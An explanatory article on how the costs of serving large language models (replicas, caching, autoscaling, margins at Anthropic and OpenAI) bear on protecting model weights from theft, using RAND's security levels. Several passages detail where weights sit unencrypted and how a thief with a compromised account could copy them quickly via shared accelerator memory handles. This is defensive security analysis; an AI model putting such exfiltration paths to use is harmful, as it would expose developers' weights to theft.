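# How the economics of serving AI models work against keeping their weights secret

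## What serving a model involves and where its weights sit

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's text. Training, which sets the weights, is expensive. RAND, an American policy research organisation, cites costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A thief who takes the finished weights avoids that expense. He still needs computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, though RAND thinks he might work out the architecture from the weights. He can then use the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

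Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access to the models. The customer sends text over the internet and gets text back. Engineers call running a trained model to answer requests *serving* or *inference*.

Serving a model makes its weights harder to keep secret, because the machines that answer requests need them. Serving more customers takes more machines, and the cheapest or soonest available ones may be in another company's building or use another make of chip. How much this raises the risk of theft depends on where exactly the weights are and how the risks in different places combine.

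### One request, there and back

When a user pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the text travels to the provider's data center, where an *AI gateway* receives it. According to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), draft guidance from the American standards agency NIST, the gateway counts tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), enforces rate limits, filters content and routes each request to a suitable server. None of these jobs requires the weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the same separation in its own planned design, where an API server is separate from the inference server and only the inference server receives weights.

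The request passes through the gateway to a *replica*, one complete working copy of the model. Replicas run on *accelerators*, chips built for AI computation, and a big model needs many of them. Some frontier models took up a terabyte or more in 2024, according to RAND. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator at the time, has 80 gigabytes of memory, though newer chips have more. A terabyte of weights therefore fills at least thirteen H100s, which in practice means two servers with eight each.

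The replica processes the whole contract, then writes the summary token by token. For each new token, the accelerators read model parameters from memory again and multiply them with numbers that represent the text so far, so a 500-token summary takes roughly 500 rounds. The finished text returns to the user through the gateway. The weights never need to cross it, although a customer can imitate some of the model's behaviour by training another model on its answers.

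### Five places where the weights lie

Weights reach an accelerator in stages, and most stages leave a copy behind.

The master copy usually sits in central *object storage*, a system that stores very large files cheaply and serves them on request. Developers that serve from several parts of the world normally add regional copies, because copying a terabyte across an ocean for every new replica would be slow. From there the weights go to the server's local disk, then to host memory (the ordinary memory beside the server's main processor), and finally to the accelerator's memory.

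Most of this copying is done for speed. *PipeBoost* (2025) notes that loading from remote storage can take more than 60 seconds, which is too long for a waiting user. *λScale* (2025) reports that loading a model of 70 billion parameters from a local disk to the accelerator takes over 30 seconds, about ten times as long as from host memory. *HydraServe* (2025) describes a program on each server that starts pulling weights into host memory before the serving software is ready for them. Host memory is scarce, so servers keep copies on disk too. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reports that on one production trace, 20 to 46% of loads found no copy in host memory.

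All of these are research systems, mostly built for platforms that handle many models. A developer with one very large model may skip a stage or merge two. Some copies of the weights also sit outside the serving path. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, but expects this to become less common.

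Weights are *at rest* in central storage, in regional copies and on local disks, where encryption is routine. Someone who steals an encrypted drive can't read the weights without the key.

Weights are harder to keep encrypted in memory than on disk, because an accelerator multiplies them with other numbers, and if they were still encrypted, the model would output noise. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for serving a large model. So a program has to fetch the key and decrypt the weights between the disk and the chip. In the design that Anthropic describes, a small loader does this and passes the decrypted weights to the accelerator. In ordinary serving, the weights then stay readable in accelerator memory for as long as the replica runs.

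Whoever controls a machine that serves a model can in principle read the model's weights. *Security Model*, a page by the AI company Cohere on who could see what during a request, treats the infrastructure provider as able to read anything in host memory. Confidential computing, the subject of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), uses hardware to prevent this. It has to cover the accelerator as well as the main processor because the weights pass through both, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out.

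Weights may still be exposed after a replica is switched off. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody properly clears an accelerator's memory after a job, the next tenant may find remnants of the data.

### RAND's five security levels

The protection that weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 distinct attack methods. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

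| Level | Attackers it should stop | Copies of the weights | People and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mainly in ordinary cloud data centers, with at least 128-bit encryption | Relevant groups of employees; a log of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | On servers only, with 256-bit encryption and control of stray copies | Relevant employees, up to the full development team; hardware security keys |
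| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | In a few centrally managed locations, on machines that no other organisation shares | Caps of 100, 50 and 20 people, by type of access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | In physically separate setups, with hardware limits on outgoing data | No person or pair of people can reach the machines without further approval |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a completely isolated network, except for production use | Supervision for everyone |

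These levels are benchmarks for calibration and have no legal force. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to protecting research know-how.

The important restriction on copying starts at SL3, where several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each act of copying the full weights. RAND gives "duplicating a production model" as one example. One approval may cover a fixed number of copies in advance, so SL3 still allows a thousand replicas, but somebody has to decide on the number.

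SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights, but it allows storage with a cloud provider on a network reserved for sensitive data. These rules are consistent only if the provider can host the machines without being able to read what is on them, and ordinary serving does not guarantee this. RAND suspects that standard cloud service will be inadequate for SL4.

The cap on the number of people with access depends on the kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code against the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the total number of people with access falls to something like the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

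A rough calculation suggests why the number of people with access matters even behind a good interface. Under one of RAND's example quotas, each researcher can output one gigabyte per month. One thief would then need 1,000 months to take a terabyte of weights, while fifty compromised accounts would need 20. Compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4 first would cut that to five months and leave a model that still works decently. To allow for such compression, RAND advises developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

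### Four counts of exposure

*Exposure* here means the machines, operators, people and software through which somebody could take usable weights. Four counts give a rough picture of it:

1. Machines that hold weights now.
2. Machines that have held them at any time in the past year.
3. Operators, meaning companies with physical or administrative control of those machines.
4. Serving stacks, meaning the distinct sets of drivers, compilers, libraries and server software that run the model on each kind of accelerator.

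The number of machines that hold the weights at some point during a year can be much larger than the number that hold them now. Suppose a developer runs 500 replicas on two servers each, so that 1,000 machines hold the weights today. If 200 of those machines are replaced each month by others that have never held the weights, the yearly count reaches 3,400, although the fleet has not grown. Surges in demand cause some of this turnover, and *InstantInfer* (2026) lists crashes and model updates as further reasons for loading weights afresh. A machine that has left the fleet may still have the file on its disk, and an intruder who copied the weights while it was in use still has his copy. *Tangram* (2025) proposes deliberately keeping parameters in accelerator memory after a model instance has shut down, in case the next request is for the same model.

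The measure counts operators separately because each one brings its own administrators, technicians, guards and suppliers. It includes most of the people outside the developer in this way, but it leaves out the developer's own staff, for whom RAND's caps remain the better guide.

Each software stack is a separate security risk because a flaw in one driver can compromise every machine that runs it. Nvidia's chips use the CUDA software platform and AMD's use ROCm, so a developer that serves models on both must defend two sets of low-level code.

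### How separate risks combine

Suppose the weights sit with several operators, and the chance that thieves succeed against operator 1 in a given year is p1, against operator 2 it is p2, and so on. The weights stay secret only if every operator holds out. Operator 1 holds out with probability 1 − p1. If the risks are independent, the chance that all of them hold out is the product of such terms, and the chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

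P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

If ten operators each have a 1% annual risk, P = 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6% a year and 39.5% over five years. The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate of any operator's actual security.

The formula takes "at least one" as its test because one stolen copy is enough. A depositor who spreads money over ten banks limits what a single robbery can cost. A developer that spreads weights over ten operators gives the thief ten chances at the whole prize. (A single server may hold only its share of a large model in accelerator memory. That is limited comfort: its disk may hold the full file, and RAND cautions that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.)

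One weak operator can also add more risk than many strong ones combined. If nine operators each have a 0.1% chance of theft and a tenth has a 5% chance, the total is 5.9%, and dropping the tenth lowers it to 0.9%. RAND likewise notes that thieves can still get the weights from a less secure extra copy, however well the other copies are protected.

The formula gives badly wrong results when applied to machines instead of operators, because the machines' risks are far from independent. Machines in one hall run the same software image, have the same administrators and often get their keys from the same system, so an attack that works on one will usually work on the rest, and one that fails will usually fail on them too. If each machine has a risk of 0.01% a year, the formula ignores this overlap and gives a combined risk of 9.5% for 1,000 machines and 63% for 10,000.

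A better model includes one risk shared by the whole hall, say 1%, and a tiny separate risk for each machine, say one in a million, for accidents such as a drive going missing before it is wiped. The total risk is then about 1.0% with one machine and about 1.1% with a thousand. The thousandth machine adds about 0.0001 percentage points, while a second operator with its own independent 1% risk adds almost a full point, about ten thousand times as much. Like a new operator, a new serving stack adds a new shared weakness, even if only a few machines run it.

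Operators may also share weaknesses. Two of them may run the same Nvidia driver or depend on the same credentials at the developer. If ten operators, each with a 1% risk, shared every weakness, they would all be breached together or not at all, and the combined risk would be 1%. The true figure probably lies between 1% and the 9.6% for fully independent operators, and is closer to 9.6% the less they have in common.

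The number of machines matters more when the added machines differ from the old ones. A server in another building has different guards, and a server that a cloud company rents to other customers the following week is exposed to different people. Repeatedly moving a model onto such machines adds new risks even if the size of the fleet stays the same.

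## How the cost of a token is built up and what falling prices do to margins

A developer's incentive to spread its weights over more machines and operators depends on what a token costs and what it sells for. The same figures can be used to estimate what the developer loses when a security measure slows its servers or leaves some idle.

### From machine hours to tokens

A server costs roughly the same each hour whether it is busy or not, because most of the bill is rent, or the loss in value of hardware that the developer has bought. The cost of a token therefore depends on how many tokens the server produces in that hour:

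cost per million tokens = hourly machine cost / (tokens per hour at full load × utilization)

Tokens per hour are in millions here. *Utilization* is the share of a fleet's possible output that the fleet actually produces and somebody uses.

A hypothetical server with eight accelerators costs $24 an hour and can produce 36 million tokens an hour at full load. At 60% utilization it produces 21.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $24/21.6, or $1.11. At 50% it produces 18 million, and the cost per million rises to $1.33.

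The 36 million figure is only possible because of *batching*. For a single user, reading the parameters from memory for each token takes far longer than the arithmetic that follows. Servers therefore handle many requests together, reading each block of weights once and using it to compute the next token for every request in the batch.

If one such pass takes 25 milliseconds, a lone user on the server gets 40 tokens a second, or 144,000 an hour, at a cost of $167 per million tokens. With 250 users in the batch, each still gets 40 tokens a second, but the server produces 10,000 a second, or 36 million an hour, and at full load the cost falls to 67 cents per million.

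Memory and speed limit the size of a batch. The server keeps intermediate results for each conversation in accelerator memory, and a long contract pasted into a conversation takes up much more of it than a short question. Larger batches also need more arithmetic, so beyond some size each pass takes longer and every user waits longer for an answer. The developer has to choose a maximum batch size, and "full load" means running at that size all the time.

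The batch limit sets a server's maximum output, and demand determines how much of that maximum it produces. With only 125 users instead of 250, the server runs constantly, but its utilization is only about 50%. Splitting the same customers between two fleets can also lower utilization, because each fleet has fewer requests to batch.

### Slow servers and idle servers

Encrypting the weights in memory slows a server down. Suppose, for illustration, that it cuts throughput by 3%. The server would then produce 34.9 million tokens an hour at full load instead of 36 million, and at 60% utilization the cost of a million tokens would rise from $1.11 to about $1.15.

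The effect on the business shows in the *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. The table uses an assumed price of $2 per million tokens. Its last row is based on the further assumption that the developer has rented half of its servers at short notice and pays 50% more for that half.

| Case | Cost per million tokens | Gross margin at $2 |
|---|---|---|
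| 60% utilization | $1.11 | 44% |
| 60% utilization, 3% less throughput | $1.15 | 43% |
| 50% utilization | $1.33 | 33% |
| 60% utilization, half the servers at a 50% premium | $1.39 | 31% |

Encryption's 3% slowdown costs as much as a fall in utilization from 60% to 58.2%. A fall from 60% to 50% costs as much as a slowdown of almost 17%. Idle capacity can therefore cost a developer considerably more than encryption, so the main financial concern is security measures that leave machines idle. An isolated fleet may be expensive even if its servers run at full speed, because the spare ones can't be used for other work at night.

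Idle capacity is hard to avoid because developers buy machines long before they know how many they will need. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a laboratory that buys too much erodes its margins, while one that buys too little can't meet demand and loses customers. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* says Anthropic would like to build exactly what it needs but cannot forecast how much that is. Overestimates are expensive because, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, Anthropic pays for computing power under its non-cancellable contracts whether it uses it or not.

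### How fast prices fall

Estimates of how fast prices are falling differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., Epoch AI, 2025) tracks the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., MIT FutureTech, 2025) tracks the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given level of performance, which fell by an estimated 5- to 10-fold a year.

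The second measure counts how many tokens a model uses as well as what each one costs. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price drops from $10 to $2 per million tokens while an average answer grows from 1,000 tokens to 4,000, the price per token falls by 80%, but the cost of an answer falls by only 20%, from 1 cent to 0.8 cents. Customers care about the cost of the answer, and the developer needs enough machines to generate all 4,000 tokens.

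Both studies also hold performance fixed, but many customers move to a stronger model when one comes out. The average price a laboratory collects per token can therefore fall far more slowly than either study estimates.

Anthropic's latest reductions are much smaller than these yearly rates, though each is a single step from one model to its successor. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes the company's explanation, "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency". The figures are per task, so part of the saving may come from models that need fewer tokens.

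Falling prices have had a modest effect on revenue so far. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would have been about 3.5% higher, assuming customers had used the models just as much at the old prices.

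### When prices and costs fall together

Gross margin is 1 minus cost divided by price. If the price in the example falls by 40%, from $2 to $1.20, and the cost also falls by 40%, from $1.11 to 67 cents, the margin stays at 44%. If the cost falls by only 20%, to 89 cents, the margin drops to 26%. If the cost falls by 60%, the margin rises to 63%.

Falling prices therefore reduce margins only when costs fall more slowly. Costs fall because new chips produce more tokens for the same money and electricity, better software allows bigger batches, and smaller models match the answers of older, larger ones. 22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, expects average token prices to keep falling but thinks Anthropic could still increase its margins, because the next generation of chips yields many more tokens per watt. Anthropic says it made its September price cuts "while preserving our margins".

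A security measure that takes 3% of throughput takes 3% on new chips too, so its cost per token falls as tokens get cheaper to produce. But guards, audits and a separate building cost the same however fast the chips are, so their cost per token falls only if the developer sells more tokens. If prices drop and the developer sells the same number of tokens, these fixed costs take up a growing share of its revenue.

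### Anthropic's accounts

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess at the margins of AI laboratories. PitchBook (2026), a provider of financial data, estimated from computing data that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic then had to publish its accounts because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC, the American securities regulator, on 26 October and added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amendment's interim statements, which cover January to September 2026, are unaudited.

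| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure, all purposes | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Gross margin | 12% | 85% |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, while the cost of serving customers slightly more than doubled. The company spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*). In the latter quarter it also made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the period shown.

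PitchBook's 44% estimate of gross margin was far too low. It is closer to the 52% of revenue left in that quarter after all computing costs, including those for research.

However, the 85% overstates how profitable the business is. It leaves out the cut taken by cloud companies that resell Claude, which Anthropic books under sales and marketing. Tom's Hardware calculates that 66% of revenue is left after these partner fees and marketing. The cost of serving paying customers also excludes free use of Claude, which may have cost up to $640 million in the half-year.

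The largest cost that gross margin omits is that of developing the models. A conventional software company can sell a product for years after writing it, whereas models that Anthropic had released in the previous six months earned over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic stopped developing new models, it would presumably soon lose most of that revenue. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) illustrates the effect by counting half of research and development as a direct cost, which lowers the first-half gross margin to about 55.5%. The newsletter acknowledges that the one-half share is arbitrary.

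A shortage of machines may also have improved the figures. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had available. A company in that position seldom has to run half-empty batches or cut prices to fill them. Tom's Hardware suspects that the shortage, along with gains in efficiency, held down serving costs.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion, but its computing and infrastructure costs rose to $9.9 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations and $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments. That computing made up about half of the quarter's computing bill and, in Anthropic's words, "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year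 contracts. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, the operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

The $104 billion net loss for the first nine months is a poor measure of how the business is doing. Most of it comes from a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares. The notes became more valuable because investors put a higher value on the company, and Anthropic paid no cash as a result.

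### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified it. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, or $2.60 for each dollar earned, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

OpenAI paid close to half of the $34 billion, and about 81% of its cost of revenue, to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. These shares alone are not enough to calculate a gross margin to compare with Anthropic's 85%, and the two companies may also divide their computing between serving and research differently. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses have since grown. OpenAI's figures are audited but leaked and almost a year old, while Anthropic's for 2026 are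 official and recent but unaudited.

### Whether thin margins squeeze security

Falling prices may leave laboratories with thin margins, which may lead them to spend less on security. If the gross margin is m and a security measure raises the cost of serving by a fraction s, then at a given price the margin falls by s × (1 − m), so the same measure reduces a thin margin by more than a wide one.

A measure that made serving 10% more expensive would have cut Anthropic's gross margin from 12% to about 3% in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, the same measure would have cut it from 85% to about 83.5%, at a cost of roughly $240 million. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo addresses people who doubted that AI companies could serve their models profitably. The 85% margin is also a reason to question the view that Anthropic can't afford to protect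 the weights it serves.

A lack of cash is not the obstacle either. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and raised another $81.3 billion when it went public in November.

The argument from thin margins is stronger for operating profit, which also subtracts research, salaries and other operating expenses. Anthropic's adjusted operating income was $2.5 billion in the third quarter. If serving still took about 15% of revenue, as in the first half, a security measure that raised the cost of serving by 10% would have used up about a tenth of that income, enough to concern an executive who has promised shareholders rising profits.

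Margins may also get thinner. By early November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If they do, utilization falls and the cost of each remaining token rises. OpenAI lost more in 2025 than it earned, so it may already be under more pressure to save, though its losses alone don't show that it skimps on protecting weights.

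A shortage of machines probably puts more pressure on security now than a shortage of money does. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reported that stricter usage limits and frequent outages at Anthropic had driven some business customers to competitors. Anthropic repeated in its November amendment that demand exceeded its available computing, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

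A slowdown costs a developer more when servers are scarce. A developer that can easily get more servers can make up for a 3% loss of throughput by adding about 3% more. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, that would have cost about $70 million. If it couldn't get more servers and could have sold every token, it would have lost 3% of its sales instead, or about $490 million. This gap widens as gross margin rises, so the margins that make security affordable also make each lost token more expensive.

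The $490 million is an upper bound. Lost throughput reduces sales only when the fleet is full, and even then a laboratory can make up the loss with machines from its researchers. Anthropic manages its capacity as a single pool and assigns it wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Anthropic used at most 27% of its computing to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026, so making up for a 3% slowdown would have diverted less than 1% of the total from other work. The weights could therefore be encrypted without turning customers away, though researchers might object.

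Which protections a laboratory finds expensive depends on whether it is short of machines or revenue. In a glut of computing capacity, servers would stand idle, so a protection that slowed them by 3% would cost almost nothing in lost sales. But the laboratory would still be paying for the idle servers, which would leave less money for guards, audits and separate buildings.

Nobody outside the laboratories can directly check whether either kind of pressure has weakened protection. No laboratory appears to publish what it spends on securing the machines that serve its models, so outsiders cannot see whether that spending rose and fell with margins.

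The accounts show that when computing capacity is scarce, Anthropic rents whatever it can get at short notice, at a higher price. It expects its use of such capacity "to continue to increase in the near term", but does not say how much of it serves customers and how much goes to research. Wherever Anthropic runs Claude on these machines, it has to copy the weights onto them.

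## Autoscaling and the copying of weights to new machines

A developer can use *autoscaling* to add and remove replicas automatically as demand changes through the day. This saves money because fewer machines stand idle, but each new replica may require copying the weights to another machine. How the weights are transferred affects what remains on that machine after the replica is removed.

### How far demand swings

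Requests come in bursts. *BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes BurstGPT, a record of real traffic in which requests to a model rose fivefold within two seconds. In *FastEEP*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) examined two months of the same record and found that 59% of ten-second windows had no requests. In busy periods, the 99th-percentile request rate was 25 times the median.

Busier services have steadier traffic because the bursts of many users partly cancel out. BurstGPT contains 1.4 million requests, or about one every four seconds. A week of conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud contains 27 million requests, or about 45 a second, and Feng and colleagues found that this traffic varied by a factor of only 1.7. A popular chatbot's traffic is probably more like Azure's, though it will still drop at night.

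Autoscaling can avoid both idle machines and waiting users, but only if new replicas start quickly. If a replica takes two minutes to start and a burst of traffic lasts one minute, the replica will be ready too late to help.

### Starting a replica in five stages

The delay before a new replica can answer is its *cold start*. According to *InstantInfer*, popular models that are already running take 0.08 to 0.81 seconds to produce the first token of their answer to a 1,000-token request. If the replica has to start first, the cold start makes up at least 99.6% of the wait.

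Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPSERVE*, describe how Huawei Cloud starts replicas on its own Ascend accelerators, in a system that had been in production for over a year. When load rises or too many answers come late, a control program goes through five stages:

1. **Prepare resources.** The program reserves accelerators and creates software containers to hold the replica, on several machines if the model is large. Because this is slow, Huawei keeps a few empty containers ready.
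2. **Pre-load the engine.** The serving software starts without a model. It loads its libraries, initialises the accelerators and connects them to each other. Huawei's engineers cut this stage by about 35%, but it still took longer than any other, so they also keep some engines running with no model in them.
3. **Load the weights.** The engine copies them into accelerator memory, either from the machine's own memory or disk or from a replica that is already running.
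4. **Warm up.** Open-source engines typically run the model on dummy input to find out how much memory is left for conversations. Huawei measures this once in advance, then sends each new replica one dummy request so that the first customer doesn't get a slow answer.
5. **Announce the replica.** The program adds the replica to the list that the request schedulers use, and they start sending it work.

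With these preparations, Huawei can start up to 64 replicas in parallel within seconds.

Only the third stage needs the weights, and for small models it is a minor part of the delay. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* reports a cold start of 74.3 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. Loading the weights took 6.9 seconds, and compiling the model for the accelerator took 24.4 seconds. Most of the rest was spent starting software and measuring memory. The paper's proposed system lets the first server to start a model share its compiled code with the others. The compiled files total only 34 megabytes and save each later server about 27 seconds. A thief might learn something about the model's architecture from them but couldn't use them to run the model.

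A developer can therefore avoid much of the cold-start delay by preparing machines that have never held the weights. But loading the weights takes longer for very large models. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured loading times for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters and an 805-gigabyte file, on four accelerators in an Nvidia GB300 server. Two existing loading programs took 73 and 117 seconds to load the model from disk. Even with the whole file in host memory, they took 46 and 67 seconds, although the hardware could have moved the data in about 1.2 seconds. The programs copied tens of thousands of small blocks separately, which left the connection idle more than 97% of the time.

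### Three places to load from

A new replica can take its weights from a local disk, from host memory or from the accelerators of a running replica. Zhu and colleagues timed all three with the same model. Their times cover only the loading of weights, not the other stages.

| Source | Loading time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | What remains when no replica is running | Path between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
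| Local disk | 73–117 seconds | A file on every prepared disk, which the developer can encrypt | Storage network, once per machine |
| Host memory | 46–67 seconds; 2.1 with FlashBoot | A copy in each machine's memory, usually readable, until the system removes it | Storage network, again whenever the machine has no copy left |
| Running replica | 0.3 seconds with FlashBoot | Nothing on the serving machines, but a source copy must exist somewhere | Network between accelerators, at every start |

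Disk copies last longest, because the file survives a restart and stays when the machine moves on to other work. But they are the easiest to encrypt, and the machine needs the key only while it starts a replica. Loading from disk is slow, however. Zhang and colleagues put the disk bandwidth of typical cloud servers at 2 to 10 gigabits per second for each accelerator. At 10 gigabits per second, a model with only 8 billion parameters takes 12.8 seconds to load.

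Host memory is faster, and its contents usually stay readable until the machine loses power. ServerlessLLM, a research system that several of these studies use for comparison, keeps recently used models in host memory. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it kept each one for five minutes. Huawei also loads models in advance when it predicts they will need more replicas. Each of its machines has 1.5 terabytes of host memory, enough for ten models of 70 billion parameters. If the prediction is wrong, a machine may hold a model's weights without ever using them to answer a request.

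*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that FlashServe, which combines demand forecasts with copies of the weights in host memory, made cold starts up to 49 times faster than loading from Amazon's S3 storage and cut the cost of idle accelerators by 32%.

The developer could encrypt the copies in host memory too, but then each start would include decrypting hundreds of gigabytes. FlashBoot's 2.1-second start leaves no time for that. A background program arranges the weights in host memory exactly as the accelerator needs them, and the accelerator copies them directly.

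A system may also pause a replica instead of shutting it down. *PhOSv1* (Sun, Wei and Chen, 2026) reports that a paused engine keeps its compiled code and control data on the accelerator, so it can skip most of the five stages when it wakes. Even without weights, 24 paused models occupied 27 of an accelerator's 80 gigabytes. A paused model also needs its weights close by to wake quickly. Feng and colleagues describe systems that move the weights of inactive instances to host memory, so a replica that has stopped answering requests may still have a full copy of its weights in the same machine.

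A new machine that copies weights from a running replica doesn't need a stored copy of its own. FlashBoot lets the new machine read the replica's accelerator memory directly. The running replica issues a 64-byte handle for each accelerator's weight memory. A machine in the same rack uses the handle to make that memory readable as if it were its own, which takes about 10 milliseconds. It then copies the weights. When there are eight new replicas, each copies from the one before it, so no single accelerator has to supply them all.

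The handles also make theft within the rack faster. Nvidia's software checks that both machines run under the same user account, but the running replica does not approve each read of its memory. A thief who took over that account on any connected machine and obtained the handles could probably copy the whole model in under a second.

At that speed, the quotas RAND recommends can't work between machines. A limit of one gigabyte a month would stop autoscaling, while any limit high enough for a new replica to start in a second would also let a thief copy the model in a second. The developer can still restrict data that leaves the cluster, but then has to protect every machine inside the cluster as if it held the weights, even one that has never run the model.

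### BlitzScale: one spare copy for the whole cluster

Zhang and colleagues built BlitzScale to avoid keeping a copy of each model on every machine. When the system starts, a central manager places one copy of each model in the host memory of one machine, and it tracks which accelerators and host memories hold each model. A new replica normally loads the weights from accelerators that already run the model, and uses the host copy only if there are none.

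The new machines form a chain to copy the weights. The first machine receives one layer of the model and passes it to the second machine while receiving the next layer, so starting several replicas takes about as long as starting one.

New machines also start processing requests before they have the whole model. A language model computes its answer layer by layer, so a machine with only the first layer can compute that layer for waiting requests and send the intermediate results to the overloaded machine. If the model has seven layers, the old machine then has six left to compute for each request. Once half the layers have arrived, the two machines share the work about equally and together handle nearly twice as many requests as the old machine alone.

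Zhang and colleagues tested BlitzScale on clusters of 32 and 16 accelerators, with models of 8 to 72 billion parameters. Compared with ServerlessLLM:

- Users waited 47 to 75% less for the first token.
- The gap between later tokens was up to 94% shorter.
- In a test with a 24-billion-parameter model, BlitzScale used 19% less accelerator time, because requests queued less and triggered fewer new replicas.

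In the same test, it used about half the accelerator time of a fixed fleet large enough for the peak and met the same response-time target. It also brought up six replicas of the model in 1.2 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds when loading from host memory on every machine.

These savings did not require more stored copies. BlitzScale kept less than one host copy per model on average, because it can drop the host copy while accelerators hold the weights. ServerlessLLM's cached copies grew in proportion to the number of machines that served the model. Suppose 100 machines serve a model in the afternoon and 20 at night. If each keeps a disk copy, the 80 that stop serving still have the file overnight. With BlitzScale's method, none of the 80 has to keep a copy, though the weights may remain in their accelerator memory until it is cleared.

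In return, the network between machines has to carry whole models many times a day. Encrypting these transfers would protect the weights from someone tapping the network, though it would slow the transfers down somewhat. Encryption wouldn't protect the weights from someone who controls the central manager, since that person could order a new replica on a machine of their choice and receive the weights as part of normal operation.

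When copying is automatic, an advance approval under RAND's SL3 needs to name the permitted machines as well as the number of copies. Otherwise, the autoscaling program may place the copies anywhere in the cluster.

BlitzScale's design fits a platform that hosts hundreds of models and reassigns accelerators from one to another. A developer with a single large model might gain less from it, since there would be fewer spare accelerators to reassign.

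### Resizing a replica instead of adding one

Many large models now have a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. Operators usually spread the experts over many accelerators, which leaves more memory on each for conversations. A single replica can therefore occupy tens or hundreds of accelerators. *ElasticMoE* (Singh, 2025) points out that adding a whole replica of that size is slow and often provides far more capacity than the extra demand requires.

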